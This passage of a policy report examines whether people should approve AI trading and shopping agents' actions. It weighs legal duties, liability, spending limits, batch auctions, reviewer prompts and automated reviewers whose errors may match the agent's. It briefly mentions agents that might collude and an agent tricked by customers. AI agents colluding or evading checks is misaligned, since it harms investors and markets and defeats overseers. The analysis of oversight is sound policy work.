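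Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance might be needed. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models.

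Breeden was warning about what agents might do, and she cited no market disruption that they had already caused. The Bank has remained concerned. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, and that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, also warned that agents might collude and that liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers, might fall (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

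Human approval could help against shared errors, a benefit that an average catch rate does not capture. If ten fund managers had to approve the ten mistaken sales, some might disagree with the agent and refuse. But managers who read only a summary written by the same model might make the same mistake. Approval also slows buyers, and a lack of buyers made the 2010 crash worse.

### Where history is a poor guide

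Engineers built the earlier systems to do particular jobs. MCAS only adjusted an aircraft's tail, and a regulator had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it. A general AI agent can both buy batteries and negotiate a lease. Almost anyone can use such an agent, and its behaviour may change when the AI company releases a new model.

This removes the step where somebody had to prove that a change was safe. Gardhouse and colleagues show how this gap affects the European Union's AI Act. The Act rests on tacit assumptions that regulators can identify a system's boundaries when a firm deploys it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each firm involved has a clear role. All of these assumptions become less reliable when an agent adapts and acquires new tools. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents may fall outside that category.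 The EU has also postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

Testing one version of an agent may also reveal little about the next version. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter how these models behave, and that a model that succeeds once may not succeed consistently. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for "more extensive model testing" before and after release, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*.

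Another difference is that AI agents in markets deal with people who can profit by tricking them, whereas nobody was trying to trick MCAS into pushing an aircraft's nose down. The vending machine's customers tricked its agent, and a seller could do the same to a buyer's agent.

Trading algorithms are a closer precedent for AI agents than aircraft are. Firms could change them often without a regulator certifying each version, and rivals could exploit their weaknesses. Stock trading also gave up the most human approvals of the three industries, which makes it a less reassuring precedent than aviation. But software can be corrected faster than aircraft. Boeing needed about twenty months to return the 737 MAX to service in the United States, whereas an AI company that wanted to restore an approval step could do so for all its customers with a single update.

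### The case for fewer approvals

Many approvals of agents' actions would not be worth keeping even without competition. Suppose one grocery order in twenty contains a wrong item worth £5, and a shopper who checks the order would notice the mistake 60 per cent of the time. Checking then saves her 15p per order on average. If each check takes a minute, she saves £9 for every hour she spends checking. She might reasonably prefer to cap the agent's spending at £100 a week and stop checking.

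Unlike approval, a cap works even when no one is paying attention. But a thousand customers with low caps can still make the same bad trade on the same morning. That risk hardly matters when an agent is buying one household's groceries.

Automated checks may also protect people better than their own approval would, as they did in Anthropic's test with paid reviewers. But those reviewers were judging coding commands. It is harder to tell from the text of an order whether a share suits a particular investor or whether a supplier's terms are fair.

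Despite his warnings, Hall did not call for new regulation. According to Legal 500, he said that people have always delegated decisions to others whose interests may differ from theirs, and he stressed governance, transparency and accountability. Few investors approve each trade a pension fund makes for them. But a fund manager has a career and a licence to lose, so the comparison holds only if the firms behind an AI agent face similar consequences.

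Some customers may prefer a cautious agent. Robinhood's in-app agents ask before each trade by default, which suggests that the company expected ordinary customers to want this. Buyers can compare such settings more easily than they can compare the quality of a check, so competition may preserve a visible approval step better than a hidden safeguard. A firm may also gain customers by keeping the approval step even after customers have stopped reading what they approve.

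Reputation could also restrain large firms. JPMorgan Chase and other banks moved to restrict outside agents even though some customers wanted to use them. A bank that lets an agent empty a customer's account would lose trust across its whole business, while a small developer with few customers has much less to lose.

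## What could keep an effective check on AI agents that trade and buy?

Legal duties and greater liability could give the firms behind AI agents as much to lose as a fund manager has. Other remedies put hard limits on what agents can do, make speed less valuable in the markets they use, or improve the approval requests that people receive. Each remedy addresses a different reason that approval steps are lost, so one that helps in one market may do nothing in another.

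### Legal duties

A legal duty changes the last of the six conditions by placing the same obligation on every competitor. The best-known example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of the human tendency to trust such systems too readily.

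This is general supervision, because it doesn't require a person to approve each action. The Act requires that kind of approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the supplier's duties and those of the firm that uses the system. The supplier must build in oversight measures or specify ones for the user firm to set up, but the Act does not clearly oblige that firm to do so. The firm must, however, assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that these people could control an agent in practice. A stop button is of little use to someone who cannot follow what the agent is doing, and undoing an action requires an earlier safe state to return to, which a completed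 share purchase does not have.

Most trading and shopping agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The financial uses it covers are assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, and none of the eight areas covers trading or shopping. A general-purpose agent could still qualify under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. These treat such a system as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms, and a disclaimer alone is not enough. An assistant that buys groceries could therefore count as high-risk because an employer could also use it to screen job applicants.

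The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. They were delayed partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

Older financial law already protects some customers, depending on who runs the agent. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* describes a Swedish bank whose algorithm picks shares for wealthy clients. The bank needs a licence, must check that the service suits each client, and is accountable to the client if something goes wrong. An investor who builds her own agent to do the same work has none of these protections, and no authority supervises the agent.

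FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers in the United States, covered AI agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant chapter, *GenAI*, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It suggests that brokers consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict agents' actions, but doesn't require a particular approach. In January, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* listed trade execution among the uses that FINRA's members were beginning to explore, and stated that its observations created no new requirements.

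Brokers' existing duty to have a reasonably designed system of supervision applies whatever technology they use, so a broker whose own agent traded badly could be in breach. The guidance is much less useful for agents that customers connect themselves. The SEC and CFTC were still developing their approach to AI in July 2026, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026).

Britain's FCA published the newest guidance on 24 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and can control the risks in real time, including under stress. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to oversee agents in their area, and the FCA can fine firms or ban individuals who break its rules. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*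 reports that firms should also work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what the customer has authorised it to do.

None of these rules requires a customer's approval before her order goes through. Even if they did, a firm could comply by showing her a button that she pressed without reading. The FCA's demand for evidence is more promising because it resembles the burden of proof that EASA placed on supporters of single-pilot flight. But it applies when the product is already on sale, and producing the evidence will cost a small firm more per customer than a large one.

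### Making the firm pay

Liability addresses the problem that much of the loss falls on others. Retail customers currently bear most of the losses from their agents' trades, but they are poorly placed to prevent those losses if they cannot stop the agent in time. Robinhood has warned that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", according to The Decoder.

In the earlier model, the approval step prevented £1.20 of harm per order, but the broker bore only half of that harm and dropped the step once a faster rival arrived. The table shows what happens if a court or regulator makes the broker bear a larger share.

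| Broker's share of the harm | Saved by the step, per order | Cost of the step | Gain from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £0.60 | £0.78 | −£0.18 |
| 65% | £0.78 | £0.78 | £0 |
| 80% | £0.96 | £0.78 | £0.18 |
| 100%, but the reviewer catches only 13.6% | £0.27 | £0.78 | −£0.51 |

At 80 per cent the broker keeps the step. If its rival faces the same liability, the prisoner's dilemma also disappears. If the other broker drops the step, each is £0.18 per order better off keeping it. If the other keeps it, each earns £0.48 by doing the same and £0.30 by dropping it. Neither needs an agreement or an inspector to keep the step.

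The last row shows that even full liability does not make a review worth keeping if it catches few bad orders. But full liability does give the broker a strong reason to find a better check, because each bad order that gets through now costs the broker £2,000.

Catalini and colleagues recommend liability that covers rare, very large losses, and they expect firms to start selling insurance for the results of agents' work. An insurer could refuse cover to a firm with poor checks on its agents. The argument is theoretical, but there is some evidence from cash machines. In 2001 the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how countries treated disputed withdrawals. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove her wrong, while banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands could often leave her with the loss. Anderson reported that American banks had less fraud despite spending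 less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. His comparison did not rule out other differences between the countries as the cause.

Deciding who should bear a loss is harder for trades than for cash withdrawals, because even a careful agent makes some losing trades. If a broker refunded every loss, customers could take wild risks and keep only the gains. The broker should pay only when the agent departs from its instructions, so someone has to establish what the customer told it to do. That is easy if she asked for $200 of Ford shares, but nearly impossible if she asked for "something promising". Signed records of her instructions, such as those in Google's payment protocol, would help.

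Firms may also respond to liability by raising prices or turning agents away. In its guidance, the FCA already asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liability they would take on if they did. A small developer may be unable to pay for a large loss, in which case the rule would also need to require insurance.

### Hard limits, with approval for exceptions

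With hard limits in place, an automated check can handle ordinary actions while a person decides the exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and recommend it because it saves the reviewer's attention for decisions that need judgement.

Suppose an investor lets her agent spend up to $200 per order and $1,000 a week, buy only shares and funds, and keep trading until the account has lost 10 per cent. If four of its hundred orders in a month exceed a limit, she reviews only those four. The weekly cap stops the agent from splitting a large purchase into small ones to get around the $200 limit.

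Limits on transaction size work well against orders and payments that are mistakenly too large. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a* (2026) reports that a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A $100 cap on transfers would have stopped the payment whatever caused the error. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of its trader's mistaken order.

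The US market access rule makes brokers limit the size of orders, but the limits protect the broker and the market, so an order for $5,000 passes easily even if the customer wanted to spend $50. A rule for agents could require every account to start with limits that suit the customer, enforced on the firm's servers. It could also make the customer wait a day before raising them. British gambling sites must do this with deposit limits, which a customer can lower immediately but raise only after at least 24 hours.

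The main weakness of limits is that an agent can keep making bad purchases within them. Limits can also drift, as Citigroup's did. A loss limit is inexact because a price can fall well past it before the agent stops. If thousands of agents sell everything at the same limit, they will push the price down further. A limit that only stops new purchases avoids this, but the customer still holds shares that may keep falling.

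Limits also cause customers to miss opportunities, because an exception that comes up at night has to wait until they wake up and approve it.

### Markets where speed matters less

Frequent batch auctions and speed bumps reduce what traders lose by waiting. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then executes them all at a single price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. A speed bump briefly delays incoming orders, usually to give traders who have posted prices time to update them.

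The time between auctions determines who benefits. If news arrives at a random moment, a slow trader misses the next auction only if the news comes too late for her to respond. If auctions were a tenth of a second apart, a firm 10 microseconds slower than its rival would miss one in 10,000, but a person who needs thirty seconds to approve an order would always miss the next one. Auctions would have to be five minutes apart for her to miss only one in ten.

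The designs that economists usually propose for stock markets would therefore give firms time for slower, more thorough automated checks, but would not bring back human approval of each order. The extra time would still be useful, since brokers once let clients skip broker checks to save microseconds. The savings for investors that Aquilina and colleagues estimated are a separate argument for these designs.

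Results from markets that tried these designs are mixed. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds, but let some traders who posted prices avoid it. A study by Haoming Chen and three co-authors found that this raised trading costs on other Canadian exchanges. Researchers at the Bank of Canada and the country's market regulator examined the same change and found no effect on costs across the market. Because the delay did not apply to everyone, neither study shows what a uniform delay would do.

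Taiwan's stock exchange ran on batch auctions for many years, five seconds apart towards the end, so a large market can use them. But it switched to continuous trading in March 2020, and exchanges elsewhere have little reason to adopt auctions. Eric Budish, who proposed frequent batch auctions with two colleagues, has argued in later work that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, and would lose that income if speed mattered less. A single exchange that adopts auctions may also lose traders who want to buy immediately. Regulators would probably have to require auctions.

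The idea has more promise for purchasing. A marketplace where firms' agents bid for space on lorries could set a deadline for bids that leaves managers time to approve them. Governments already set such deadlines when they buy through sealed bids. However, a lorry that is ready early would have to wait, and a marketplace can impose a deadline only on its own members.

### Fewer and better prompts

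Better prompts raise the reviewer's catch rate. None of the six conditions covers this directly, but in the broker's model a higher catch rate makes the step worth more to the firm.

Mitchell and colleagues propose adding friction where it makes a person think. A reviewer could write down her own decision before seeing the agent's, or choose among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. At a high-stakes moment, the system could prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind. It could also let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the related actions together. A manager who saw five battery orders on one screen would notice the duplication she missed when they arrived one by one.

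Some experimental evidence supports adding friction. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Participants accepted wrong advice less often if they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than if they saw the advice straight away with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so these may be hard to sell. Choosing ingredients is also very different from approving hundreds of orders a week, so the results may not carry over.

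Planted errors can show whether reviewers still check what they approve. Airports test security staff this way, by occasionally showing a weapon on their screens that is not in the bag. A purchasing manager who reviews 40 orders a day could receive two false ones, which the system would block if she approved them. After fifty working days, her employer could roughly estimate her catch rate from a hundred tests. If the rate was falling, the firm could give her a break, retrain her or move her to other work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to decide her pay. She might also learn to recognise the planted errors instead of the real ones.

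The remaining proposals concern how firms organise the work. Reviewers would take regular breaks and rotate between tasks, including doing the same task without AI, to keep the knowledge they need to judge an agent's work. They would not approve orders that benefit them personally, and firms would drop targets that reward fast approval. All this takes paid time. If each of ten reviewers spent one day a month doing the work by hand, the firm would lose about half of one person's working year annually.

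Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures on people who oversee agents, and many of the measures depend on having an employer. A retail investor cannot rotate with a colleague or separate her role from her own interests. But a broker can send her fewer prompts, group small decisions together by default, and show the total amount first.

### Software that reviews software

An automated reviewer would make many of these prompts unnecessary. It can read every order in full, does not tire, and costs little. It is good at spotting an order that contradicts a clear instruction, a payment to an unknown account, or a price far from the market price. In Anthropic's test, it caught many more of the dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

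But that test used commands that the experimenters had planted, so it could not measure how often the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent, which matters most if both use similar models. Suppose an agent places 100 harmful orders and the reviewer misses one in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, ten harmful orders get through. But suppose half of the harmful orders come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, so that it misses all 50 of those and one in ten of the rest. Then 55 get through, although a firm that tested the reviewer only on planted errors would still expect ten.

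Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, and argue that shared blind spots spread when firms use AI to verify AI. A 2025 study of several hundred language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues supports the concern. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used exam-style questions, so it does not measure how often two models would misread the same market announcement.

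Buying the reviewer from another supplier may therefore help less than a firm expects. It may help more to give the reviewer different information, such as prices from a separate source and the customer's original words instead of the agent's summary. Simple rules such as a fixed cap are also useful, because neither a misread news report nor a persuasive seller can change them.

Software also cannot be held accountable for a wrong decision, since nobody can fine it or withdraw its licence. The FCA holds firms and their senior managers responsible even if another company supplies the system. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, wants identifiable people at each firm to be accountable for its models and their results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. That person needs regular test results and the power to change the reviewer's settings and stop the agent.

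### Leaving the choice to users

Many customers want fewer approval steps. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes people who use agents to run strategies that only professionals could run before, without watching a screen all day. Traders told the newspaper that agents help them make objective decisions. An executive at the broker Moomoo estimated that agents could account for about 20 per cent of its trading volume by the end of the year. Forcing these customers to approve every order would take away much of what they value, and they would probably approve orders carelessly.

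One young investor in the article turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months, but people whose agents lost money have less reason to talk to reporters. Realtid cites research in which AI models that designed investment strategies tended to pick a few expensive, much-discussed companies and did no better than funds that track the market. Customers are entitled to make poor investments with their own money. Letting them turn off approval is easiest to justify when the product has it on by default, explains what turning it off means, and limits possible losses to what they can afford.

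That case does not extend to harm that falls on others, such as harm from agents herding. US lawmakers have also raised that danger with the SEC, according to Finder. A customer deciding whether to approve her own orders has no reason to consider herding, and her share of the effect is too small to notice. Regulators could let her switch off approval for a $50 purchase and still require her broker to be able to stop all its customers' agents at once.
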